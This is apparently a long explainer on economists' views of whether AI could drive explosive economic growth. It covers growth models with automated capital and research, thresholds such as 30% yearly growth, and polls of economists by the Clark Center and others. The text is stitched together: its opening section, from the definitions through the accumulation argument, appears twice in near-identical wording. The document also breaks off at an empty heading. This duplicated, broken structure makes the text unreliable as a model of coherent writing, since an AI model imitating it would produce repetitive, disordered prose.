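# Economists' Views on Whether AI Will Cause Explosive Economic Growth

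## What a growth explosion is and why automation might cause one

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and economic growth is the yearly increase in GDP after adjusting for inflation. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Output can grow because more people work, because each worker has more equipment, or because the same people with the same equipment produce more. Economists track this last kind of growth with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They usually use TFP growth as a stand-in for technical progress, though strictly it is whatever growth remains after accounting for changes in labour and capital.

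US income per person has grown steadily since 1870, by about 2% a year on average. The economist Charles Jones starts from that fact in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), in a passage reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in that period, and several of them sped up research. Yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate, and perhaps all of them were needed just to maintain it. On that reading, AI would be another technology that helps keep growth at 2%.

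Over a longer period, however, growth has accelerated. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, looks at estimates of world output over 10,000 years. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took thousands of years and the second about five hundred. Davidson acknowledges that the ancient figures are very rough. Still, extrapolating from the last 150 years gives 2% growth forever, while extrapolating from the last 10,000 gives another jump. Extrapolation won't settle which is right, so most of the debate is about mechanisms.

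### Three things "AI will raise growth" can mean

Economists who agree that AI will raise growth may have very different outcomes in mind. One may mean a level effect, a one-time rise in output that lifts growth for some years before it returns to its old rate. Jones offers an illustrative calculation in which AI takes over all cognitive work, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19% higher. If that gain arrived evenly over ten years, growth would run at about 3.8% a year instead of 2% for the decade, then return to 2%. People would stay 19% richer than they would otherwise have been.

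Level effects can be large. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built three scenarios in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% above its path without AI. They assign no probabilities to these scenarios. In the most extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. The model ends that year, and five years of very fast growth look much the same whether they are a large level effect or the start of growth that never slows down.

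Another economist may mean a lasting but moderate rise in growth, say from 2% to 3% a year. The Industrial Revolution was a change of this kind. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models, describes it as a permanent step from near zero to something over 2% a year. A large modern step might resemble the one in a simulation study by the research organisation RAND, where annual GDP growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher if AI could fully replace people than if it only assisted them. A rise of that size would make the economy different from today's, but it would not be explosive by any definition in common use.

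Growth can also keep accelerating, so that the rate itself rises year after year. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two such cases. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity on a particular date. Physics rules out a Type II explosion, but it also rules out ordinary exponential growth that continues forever. Trammell and Korinek argue that what matters is whether the economy could follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or another scarce resource limits it.

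### How fast counts as explosive

A growth explosion, or explosive growth, means total output growing far faster than rich countries have ever experienced. Davidson set the threshold at more than 30% a year for gross world product, and later work has generally kept it. World output has grown at about 3% a year since 1900, and Davidson was asking whether it could grow ten times faster, so the threshold is more a round multiple than a theoretical boundary. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps the 30% figure but defines an explosive year more precisely, as one in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes an economy that is only recovering from a disaster.

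Other writers set the bar at 10% a year instead of 30%. A rate of 10% is roughly the most that a large economy has kept up for decades. Chinese GDP grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, largely because China was catching up with technology that richer countries already had.

Percentages hide how different these worlds are. Doubling times show it better.

| Growth per year | Time for the economy to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) |
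|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

The top two rows are close to what economists forecast in the fullest survey on the subject, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The lower growth rate is close to their forecast when they consider everything that might happen, and the higher one is close to their forecast when they assume very rapid AI progress. The higher rate shortens the doubling time by eight years. The 30% growth in the bottom row would be a much larger change. At that rate, a child born today would finish school in an economy more than a hundred times its present size.

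### The argument from accumulation

It takes only one unusual assumption to get an explosion out of an ordinary growth model. The ordinary model is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponent a says how much capital contributes. It equals capital's share of income, which in rich countries is about one third. Double K and L together and output doubles, because you have built a second set of factories and staffed it with a second workforce. Double K alone and output rises by only 26% or so, because the same people must now mind twice as many machines.

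A society can accumulate capital by turning part of its output into machines, but it can't accumulate workers that way. Before about 1880 it could, in a sense, because more output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then, during the demographic transition, fertility fell as incomes rose, and extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. Davidson thinks this is probably why growth stopped accelerating, though he allows that research may simply have got harder at around the same time.

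With L fixed, each new machine adds less output than the one before, until all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. Only a rising A keeps growth going. In the long run, output per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by (1−a), so if a is one third, TFP growth of 1.33% a year supports 2% annual growth in income per person.

Now suppose someone builds a machine that can do any job a person can, cheaply enough that firms prefer it. Trammell and Korinek later rewrote their survey, and in the new version Trammell and Korinek (2023), again under the title *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write output in this world as a sum: what the machines make plus what the people make. The machines multiply and the people don't, so the human part shrinks to almost nothing next to the rest. What remains is

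Y = A K

which is the old equation with a raised from one third to one. Twice the machines now make twice the output, however many there are already. If society reinvests a share s of what it produces, the economy grows at about s × A a year, less wear and tear, and it does so without any technical progress at all. Machines don't have to be perfect stand-ins for people, either. It is enough that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (how easily one can replace the other) goes above 1. Most estimates today put it at or below 1.

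The US capital stock is worth about $70 trillion and yearly output is about $29 trillion, or roughly 40 cents of output per dollar of capital. If that ratio holds and a fifth of output is reinvested, s × A gives growth of about 8% a year before wear and tear. That is much faster than 2% but well short of 30%. To reach 30% at the same reinvestment rate, each dollar of capital would have to yield $1.50 of output a year.

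Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers could be cheap enough to cause explosive growth. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and calculate that matching it with 2023 hardware would cost about $15,000. The average American worker produces about $175,000 of output a year, so a $15,000 machine that could do the same job would pay for itself in weeks or months. In their model, which holds technology constant, growth passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that society reinvests. At $15,000, that requires a share of at least about 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country.

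The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If an AI worker needs ten times as much computing, it costs $150,000, and the condition fails unless society invests everything it produces. On the other hand, the calculation holds the price of computing constant, and that price has been falling for decades. But it also makes the strong assumption that AI software is as efficient as the brain. I think the calculation shows little more than that 30% growth isn't absurd under ordinary assumptions about saving.

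## What a growth explosion is and why automation might cause one

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and economic growth is the yearly rise in GDP after adjusting for inflation. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Output can grow because more people work, because each worker has more equipment, or because the same people produce more with the same equipment. Economists measure this last source of growth with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They usually treat TFP growth as a proxy for technical progress, though strictly it is whatever growth isn't explained by increases in labour and capital.

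Income per person in the United States has grown at an oddly steady rate since 1870, averaging about 2% a year. The economist Charles Jones starts from this fact in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), in a passage that the blog Conversable Economist reprints in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet have all arrived since then, and several such inventions sped up research itself. Yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate, and perhaps it took all of them just to sustain 2%. On that reading, AI is another invention that would help keep growth at that rate.

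Over a longer period, however, growth has accelerated. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined estimates of world output over 10,000 years for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold increase took about five hundred years, after the first had taken thousands. Davidson acknowledges that the ancient figures are very rough. Extrapolating from the last 150 years gives 2% growth indefinitely, while extrapolating from the last 10,000 gives another jump. The data can't settle which extrapolation is right, so most of the debate is about mechanisms.

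### Three things "AI will raise growth" can mean

Economists who agree that AI will raise growth may mean very different things. Some may mean a level effect, a one-time rise in output that lifts growth for some years before it returns to its old rate. In an illustrative calculation by Jones, AI takes over all cognitive work, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19% higher. If that gain arrived evenly over ten years, growth would run at about 3.8% a year instead of 2% for the decade, then return to 2%. People would remain permanently 19% richer than they would otherwise have been.

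Level effects can be large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities, in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% above its path without AI. In the most extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. The model ends that year, and a few years of very fast growth look much the same whether they are a large level effect or the start of growth that doesn't slow down.

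Another economist may mean a lasting but moderate rise, such as growth going from 2% to 3% and staying there. The Industrial Revolution was a change of this kind. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models, describes it as a permanent step from near zero to over 2% a year. A large modern step might look like the one in a simulation study by the research organisation RAND, where annual GDP growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average when AI could fully replace people than when it could only assist them. Such a rise would make the economy very different from today's, but growth would not be explosive by any definition in common use.

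Growth could also keep accelerating, with the rate itself rising every year. Trammell and Korinek divide this case into two types. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity on a particular date. Physics rules out infinite output, but it also rules out exponential growth that continues forever. They argue that the important question is whether the economy could follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or some other scarce resource limits it.

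### How fast counts as explosive

A growth explosion, or explosive growth, is growth of total output far above anything rich countries have experienced. Davidson set the threshold at more than 30% a year for gross world product, and others have adopted it. He chose a round multiple of the historical rate rather than deriving the threshold from theory. World output has grown at about 3% a year since 1900, and his companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), explains that the question was whether it could grow ten times faster. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps the 30% figure but defines an explosive year more precisely, as one in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes an economy that merely recovers from a disaster.

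Other writers set the threshold at 10% a year, which is roughly the fastest that any large economy has grown for decades at a time. Chinese GDP grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, largely because China was catching up with richer countries.

Percentages hide how different these worlds are. Doubling times show it better.

| Growth per year | Time for the economy to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) |
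|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

The 2.5% and 3.5% rows are economists' forecasts from the fullest survey on the subject, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Economists forecast the lower rate when they weigh all possible outcomes and the higher rate when they assume very rapid AI progress. The higher rate shortens the economy's doubling time by eight years. The 30% row describes a far larger change, in which a child born at the start would finish school in an economy more than a hundred times the size.

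### The argument from accumulation

It takes only one unusual assumption to get an explosion out of an ordinary growth model. The ordinary model is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponent a says how much capital contributes. It equals capital's share of income, which in rich countries is about one third. Double K and L together and output doubles, because that amounts to a second set of factories with a second workforce inside. Double K alone and output rises by only 26% or so, because the same people must now mind twice as many machines.

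A society can invest part of its output in more machines, but it can't turn output into more workers in the same way. Before about 1880, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. During the demographic transition, fertility fell as incomes rose, so extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. Davidson thinks this is probably why growth stopped accelerating, though he allows that research may have become harder at around the same time.

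If L is fixed, each new machine adds less output than the one before. Eventually all investment goes into replacing machines that wear out, and growth stops unless A keeps rising. In the long run, output per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by (1−a), so with a at one third, TFP growth of 1.33% a year supports 2% growth in income per person.

Now suppose someone builds a machine that can do any job a person can, cheaply enough that firms prefer it. Trammell and Korinek have since rewritten their survey, and in the new version Trammell and Korinek (2023), again under the title *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write output in this world as a sum: what the machines make plus what the people make. The machines multiply and the people don't, so the human part shrinks to almost nothing next to the rest. What remains is

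Y = A K

which is the old equation with a raised from one third to one. Twice the machines now make twice the output, however many there are already. If society reinvests a share s of what it produces, the economy grows at about s × A a year, less wear and tear, and it does so without any technical progress at all. Machines don't have to be perfect stand-ins for people, either. It is enough that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (how easily one can replace the other) rises above 1 and stays there. The evidence today puts it at or below 1.

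Current US figures give a rough estimate of s × A. The capital stock is worth about $70 trillion and yearly output is about $29 trillion, so each dollar of capital goes with about 40 cents of output. If that ratio held and a fifth of output were reinvested, the economy would grow about 8% a year before subtracting wear and tear on capital. That is much faster than 2% but well short of 30%. Reaching 30% at the same reinvestment rate would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.50 of output a year.

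Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers could be that productive because they could be so cheap. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and calculate that matching it with 2023 hardware would cost about $15,000. The average American worker produces about $175,000 of output a year, so a $15,000 machine doing the same job would pay for itself within months. In their model, which holds technology fixed, growth passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that society reinvests. At $15,000 per worker, that requires reinvesting about 20%, an ordinary rate for a Western country.

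The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If an AI worker needs ten times as much computing, it costs $150,000, and the condition fails unless society invests everything it makes. On the other hand, the calculation holds the price of computing constant, though it has been falling for decades. So 30% isn't absurd on ordinary assumptions about saving, provided that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain, which is a big assumption.

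### When machines do the research

If A rises while Y = A K, the growth rate rises too. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. At today's pace of TFP growth, the growth rate would take roughly a century to climb from the 8% above to 30%. Without very cheap machines, an explosion sooner than that would require A to grow faster, which research could make happen.

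The mathematician Irving J. Good wrote in 1966 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) formalized this idea using growth theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Davidson and three co-authors explain the simplest version of their model in *Supercharging AI into Explosive Growth*, an article in World Commerce Review. In this version, the growth rate of A, the level of technology, is proportional to A^φ, where φ measures the returns to past progress. If φ is below zero, every advance makes the next one harder and growth fades away. If φ is zero, growth is steady. If φ is above zero, growth accelerates and A reaches infinity in finite time.

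A positive φ means that growth eventually explodes, but the explosion may be too far off for anyone alive today to see. If growth starts at 2% a year and φ is 0.5, it reaches 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90, and the equation gives infinite growth in year 100. If φ is 2, this happens in year 25.

Two forces determine φ. Economists usually write the growth rate of A as proportional to R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort. The exponent λ captures how much extra researchers help when working at the same time, and it is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated in 2020 that the ratio λ/β is only about one third for the US economy. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation,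 states the same finding more bluntly, saying that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to hold growth in income per person constant.

Now let machines do the research, so that R grows with the stock of capital, and follow a 1% rise in A around the loop. It raises output, some of the extra output becomes machines, and the machines make more output, so that in the end capital is up by 1/(1−a) per cent. Research effort is up by the same amount, which raises the flow of ideas by λ/(1−a) per cent. Meanwhile ideas have become β per cent harder to find. Growth accelerates without limit if the gain beats the loss, that is, if λ/(1−a) > β. Trammell and Korinek credit the result to Aghion, Jones and Jones, and a little algebra makes it easier to use:

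a + λ/β > 1

With today's numbers, the sum is one third plus one third, well short of 1, so on these estimates automating research alone does not set off an explosion. Trammell and Korinek work out a case in which people remain indispensable in production, and the long-run growth rate of technology rises from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it, a lasting but modest increase. An explosion requires a to be above two thirds, which means machines must also take over a large part of ordinary production. Erdil and Besiroglu get a threshold of 0.68 by the same reasoning. If production is fully automated, a is 1, and any positive λ/β is enough for an explosion, however hard ideas are to find.

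The estimate of λ/β is the weakest part of this argument because it comes from human researchers, while the argument is about machines. Trammell and Korinek collect several reasons why machines might do better. As countries hire more researchers, the average ability of those researchers falls, whereas a lab can copy its best AI model as often as it likes. One estimate that removes this effect puts λ/β at about three fifths. The ratio appears far higher in some fields, around 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software, so research alone could meet the threshold there. The number of virtual researchers could also grow fast. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them, roughly the number of human researchers, and that stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

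But they might do worse, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million extra researchers can't shorten the wait. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* argues that the standard models implausibly assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The paper still calls an explosion likely, but on weaker evidence than people usually cite. Trammell and Korinek add that research may need information that only real production generates, in which case a huge population of virtual scientists would run short of it.

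Two 2026 papers that share an author, Anton Korinek, reach very different results because they make different choices about feedback. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, assume that better technology in one field helps research in others and that higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. The model of Korinek and colleagues leaves out much of this feedback, and physical tasks hold research back. In that model, AI's contribution to research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, though they say this figure is probably a lower bound.

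### Where the argument can fail

The chain from clever machines to 30% growth has at least four links that a sceptic can refuse.

The most important assumption is that machines take over nearly all tasks, which in the equations means that a gets close to 1. If a stopped rising at one half, the sum above would be 0.83, and growth would speed up but not explode. Many economists think a will stop rising before it gets close to 1 because of weak links, which are tasks that are hard to automate and that other tasks depend on.

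Adoption has to be fast as well. In the models, firms use machines as soon as they are cheaper than people, but contracts, habits, regulators and customers slow real firms down. Karger and colleagues reminded their survey respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Unlike tasks that are hard to automate, slow adoption postpones an explosion or spreads it out without removing the cause. When Erdil and Besiroglu added delays of a few years to their investment equation, the predicted growth rate fell only a little.

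Physical limits may not bind soon enough to prevent very fast growth. Suppose land and other natural resources take a fixed 5% share of income, a little more than they take today, and machines do everything else. Then a is 0.95, and accumulation alone no longer makes growth accelerate. But growth still settles at the growth rate of A divided by 0.05, so the 1.33% of TFP growth that now supports 2% growth would support about 27%. A resource that nothing can replace would slow growth much more, since its share of income would rise as everything else became abundant. Trammell and Korinek allow that natural resources may eventually hold output back more strongly, but they think a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future.

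A growth explosion also depends on β, which measures how quickly research gets harder. If production is fully automated, a high β only delays an explosion, but otherwise it may prevent one.

### What "expect" can mean

Suppose an economist gives a 10% chance that machines will be able to do nearly all work within some period, and is sure that growth would be 30% a year if they could and 2% if they couldn't. A headline could accurately report this economist's view with any of four figures. The median growth forecast is 2%, the probability-weighted average is 4.8%, the probability of explosive growth is 10%, and the forecast conditional on the machines existing is 30%.

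The average and median also differ in real forecasts. In RAND's simulations, fully autonomous AI raised annual growth by 3.8 percentage points on average but by 2.6 at the median, because a minority of runs with very high growth pull up the average and barely affect the median. The headline figures of Karger and colleagues are medians, so a minority of respondents who foresee an explosion would hardly affect them. Karger and colleagues also asked for both unconditional forecasts, which take every possible future into account, and conditional forecasts, which assume slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI. Someone whose unconditional forecast is 2.5% may believe that powerful AI is unlikely, or that it is likely but won't do much for growth.

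The period over which growth is measured also matters. Davidson's definition requires only one year of growth above 30%, while surveys often ask about average growth over decades. One year of 30% growth in a quarter-century of otherwise 2% growth would raise the average to only about 3%.

Davidson ran into most of these problems when he looked for expert opinion on growth to 2100. In the best survey he could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year. These answers still allow a 9% chance of explosive growth, because the survey didn't ask about outcomes less likely than one in ten. Davidson doubted that the experts meant to allow for that, because a bell curve fitted their answers well and put the chance of an explosion far below 1%.

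## What panels of prominent economists say about AI and growth

The Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls more than 80 prominent economists on economic policy. They sit on two panels, one for the United States and one for Europe, so largely the same people answer each time. Panellists respond to each statement with one of five answers, from "strongly agree" through "uncertain" to "strongly disagree". They also rate their own confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a short comment. The centre weights each vote in proportion to confidence when it calculates its headline percentages.

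The panels voted on AI and growth in 2023 and again in late 2025. Each time, about half of the weighted vote in both panels was "uncertain", and most of the rest agreed that AI would raise growth substantially. These votes are very weak evidence about whether AI will cause explosive growth, and the panellists' comments best explain why.

### The 2023 votes

In *AI and Productivity Growth*, the Clark Center asked its US panel whether ten years of AI use would substantially increase the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades. Eighteen panellists agreed, 19 were uncertain and one, William Nordhaus of Yale, disagreed. Nobody strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. In the Clark Center's European poll, which used the same wording, 17 agreed (one of them strongly), 21 were uncertain and one strongly disagreed.

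Nicholas Bloom of Stanford cast the "strongly disagree" vote, at confidence 10. He argued that growth has been slowing since the 1950s despite amazing inventions, and that ten years is far too short for any big invention to change GDP. Bloom led the 2020 research, mentioned above, on how quickly ideas get harder to find. John Van Reenen of the LSE, who worked on the same study, voted "uncertain" at confidence 5.

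Panellists also had different periods in mind. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley took the statement to be about 2033 to 2053 and agreed, because earlier general-purpose technologies took about that long to pay off. Eric Maskin of Harvard thought AI would most likely increase growth very substantially eventually, but voted "uncertain" because it might take more than ten years, so the two may hold much the same view.

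The second statement was that AI would affect growth substantially more than the internet had over the previous two decades. Among the American economists, 8 agreed, 25 were uncertain and 5 disagreed. Among the Europeans, 5 agreed, 31 were uncertain and 3 disagreed. Much of the uncertainty was about the internet, whose effect on growth economists still dispute. Richard Thaler of Chicago saw no reason to expect AI to raise growth if the internet and the smartphone together hadn't.

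A vote in favour did not necessarily mean that an economist expected faster growth. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both of MIT, agreed that AI's impact would be bigger than the internet's. But Acemoglu commented on AI slowing growth in emerging economies, and Autor commented that AI could be a bigger deal without making growth any faster, because of the harm it might do along the way.

### The same question in 2025

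The Clark Center shortened the period to the next ten years for its 2025 poll. *AI and Growth* gives that poll's results as weighted percentages, and weighting the published 2023 votes in the same way makes the two polls comparable.

| Panel | Period for the growth effect | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | Two decades, after ten years of AI use | 46% | 50% | 4% |
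| US, 2025 | Next ten years | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, 2023 | Two decades, after ten years of AI use | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| Europe, 2025 | Next ten years | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The totals barely moved, despite two years of rapid AI progress. Many panellists may have treated the two questions as roughly the same; Bloom and Maskin, for example, had been thinking about ten years all along. Taken literally, the answers would mean that the same share of economists now expected the effect a decade sooner.

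Some individuals did change their minds. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, moved from "uncertain" to "agree". Acemoglu moved from "uncertain" to the small group of doubters. In the Clark Center's list of US comments, he wrote that the applications that could raise productivity weren't around yet, and that perfecting them and getting complex organisations to adopt them takes time. His point about missing applications describes late 2025 and will date quickly, but his point about the time needed would apply to much better AI too.

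Chad Syverson of Chicago expected substantial gains from AI and thought early statistics would probably understate them and later ones overstate them. Firms that reorganise around a new technology spend time and money on work that the statistics don't count as output, so productivity can look weak during the transition. If Syverson is right, a few years of weak productivity figures would be only weak evidence against large gains from AI. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale and Kenneth Judd of Stanford both brought up politics, and Judd worried that wider income gaps could lead to policies that slow progress.

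The Clark Center also published comments from European economists. Franklin Allen of Imperial College London pointed out that current AI makes mistakes, so somebody has to check the results. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin expected part of the effect on growth to come from spending on building AI. That effect is separate from any gain in productivity and could fade once the building stops.

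### How large is "substantial"?

According to the page for its *US Economic Experts Panel*, the Clark Center has since September 2022 counted an effect as "substantial" if it makes "a difference that matters for the behavior involved". This definition works well enough for a payroll tax, where the behaviour is hiring, but for the growth rate of a whole economy it is hard to say whose behaviour is meant, and the definition contains no number.

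The panellists gave their own estimates. Blanchard thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. He added that output growth might not rise by the same amount, because it also depends on how much people work. Ricardo Reis of the LSE gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 points and called it significant. Antonio Fatás of the business school INSEAD expected growth to be higher, though by an amount "not that large", and said the word "substantial" was the key to the question.

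Half a percentage point of extra annual growth is a lot by the usual standards. An economy that grows at 2.5% instead of 2% for ten years ends up about 5% richer, and Reis's range would make it roughly 6% to 14% richer. Half a point is also about what forecasters in general expect, since the median growth forecast that Karger and colleagues collected is 2.5%, compared with the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0%. An economist with that forecast could fairly tick "agree".

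The same numbers are tiny compared with explosive growth. Growth of 10% a year would be 8 points above today's rate, or sixteen times Blanchard's half point, and 30% would be 28 points above it. Economists who expect 2.5% growth and those who expect 30% would both agree with the Clark Center's statement, so the percentage who agreed doesn't show how many expect an explosion.

The word "increase" was ambiguous. John Vickers of Oxford agreed in 2023 on the assumption that it meant an increase relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona also voted "agree". He was certain of more growth in that sense but unsure whether growth would exceed the rates of past decades. If Jones is right that it took every great invention since 1870 just to keep growth at 2%, AI could raise growth substantially in Vickers's sense while measured growth stayed at its rate of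 the past 150 years.

### What the votes leave open

In 2023, nine of the 77 economists who voted, five in the US and four in Europe, took a position that rules out explosive growth. Some disagreed that growth will rise substantially, which means they must also reject growth of 10% or 30% over the same period. Others disagreed that AI's effect will be substantially bigger than the internet's, and the internet didn't cause explosive growth.

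Four of those nine (Joseph Altonji, David Cutler and Carl Shapiro in the US, and Veronica Guerrieri in Europe) had agreed that AI would raise growth substantially. They evidently had in mind an effect at most a little larger than the internet's. They are the only panellists whose votes alone show an upper limit on the effect they meant by "agree".

The other 68 votes are compatible with nearly any view. "Uncertain" covers both Maskin, who expected a very large effect at an unknown date, and Thaler, who thought a substantial increase unlikely and gave his vote a confidence of 1. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" at confidence 10, saying she was confident that the matter was uncertain. Christian Leuz of Chicago agreed at confidence 2, because the range of possible effects was so wide. Hoxby and Leuz expressed much the same doubt, but her vote counts for more than his when votes are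 weighted by confidence. Weighting changes the 2023 totals by less than three points.

The five answers also give respondents no way to report a small chance of a very large effect. The economist described earlier, who sees a 10% chance of an explosion and otherwise expects no change, could reasonably choose "disagree" because no change is the most likely outcome, or "agree" because the small chance of an explosion more than doubles the average forecast. Most people in that position would probably choose "uncertain," and none of the three answers would reveal the 10%. Blanchard and Darrell Duffie of Stanford both explained that they agreed based on what they thought more likely than not, or on their median scenario, and a one-in-ten chance of an explosion doesn't affect a vote made that way.

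In their comments, nobody on either panel mentioned growth rates near 10%, and the only two panellists who gave figures wrote of about one percentage point. This suggests that most of them weren't thinking about explosive growth when they voted. But the comments were short and optional, and the centre hadn't asked about explosive growth.

### Other surveys of economists

No later poll of the panels seems to repeat the growth statement. In May 2026 the US panel voted on AI and work instead. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports that almost two thirds of the weighted vote was uncertain whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise unemployment, while 9% agreed and 25% disagreed. This vote may be a poor guide to whether panellists expect the kind of automation that would cause explosive growth. In published comments, several of them expected displaced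 workers to leave the labour force, and the unemployment rate would not count those workers.

Interest-rate forecasts also give indirect evidence of what economists expect from AI. In February 2026 the Clark Center (2026) asked 45 macroeconomists how the AI boom would affect inflation and the neutral real interest rate over two years. The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had been arguing that AI's productivity gains would let the Fed cut rates. Almost 60% of the economists thought the effects would be negligible, less than 0.2 percentage points, according to a news report quoted in the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

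People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, which should push interest rates up. An economist who thought explosive growth was imminent probably would not have called the effect negligible. But the answers cover only two years and don't bear on the 2030s.

Surveys of economists outside the panels are mostly vaguer. In the World Economic Forum's September 2026 survey of chief economists, 69% expected "meaningful" productivity gains from AI within a year, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026). "Meaningful" is no more precise than "substantial". The Financial Times surveyed 183 respondents in China, Europe and the US, and Semafor's *Economists expect AI to boost US productivity* (2026) reports that only 21% thought the American productivity lead would shrink. That question is about relative productivity, and America could keep its lead at any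 rate of growth.

Hundreds of economists also signed an appeal in July 2026 for immediate action on AI's economic impact, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The appeal shows that many economists are worried, but because the signers were self-selected, it can't show what share of the profession agrees with them. And an economist can worry about jobs without expecting fast growth.

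An older survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023), did include growth figures. It covered a European panel run by the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, two networks of academic economists. Of the 27 panellists who answered a question about AI's effect on world growth over the next decade, 64% expected growth of 4% to 6% a year, compared with an average of 4% over the past few decades. The other 36% expected no significant effect.

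Nobody on that panel forecast more than 6%, well below any threshold for explosive growth. This is better evidence than the Clark Center's votes, but it comes from 27 people in May 2023, most of them very unsure. Reis, who also sits on this panel, wrote that "not confident" was the most relevant part of his answer. The range of 4% to 6% is also wide, running from the old average to growth 50% faster. It even includes the modest view of Robert Kollmann of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, who thought AI might add about 0.5 percentage points to world growth without changing its long-run trend.

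## What growth rates economists forecast, all things considered

The Clark Center's panellists could vote that AI would raise growth substantially without giving a number, but Karger and colleagues asked economists for numerical forecasts. The median unconditional forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year for both 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049, compared with 2.4% over the latest five years.

### How the survey worked

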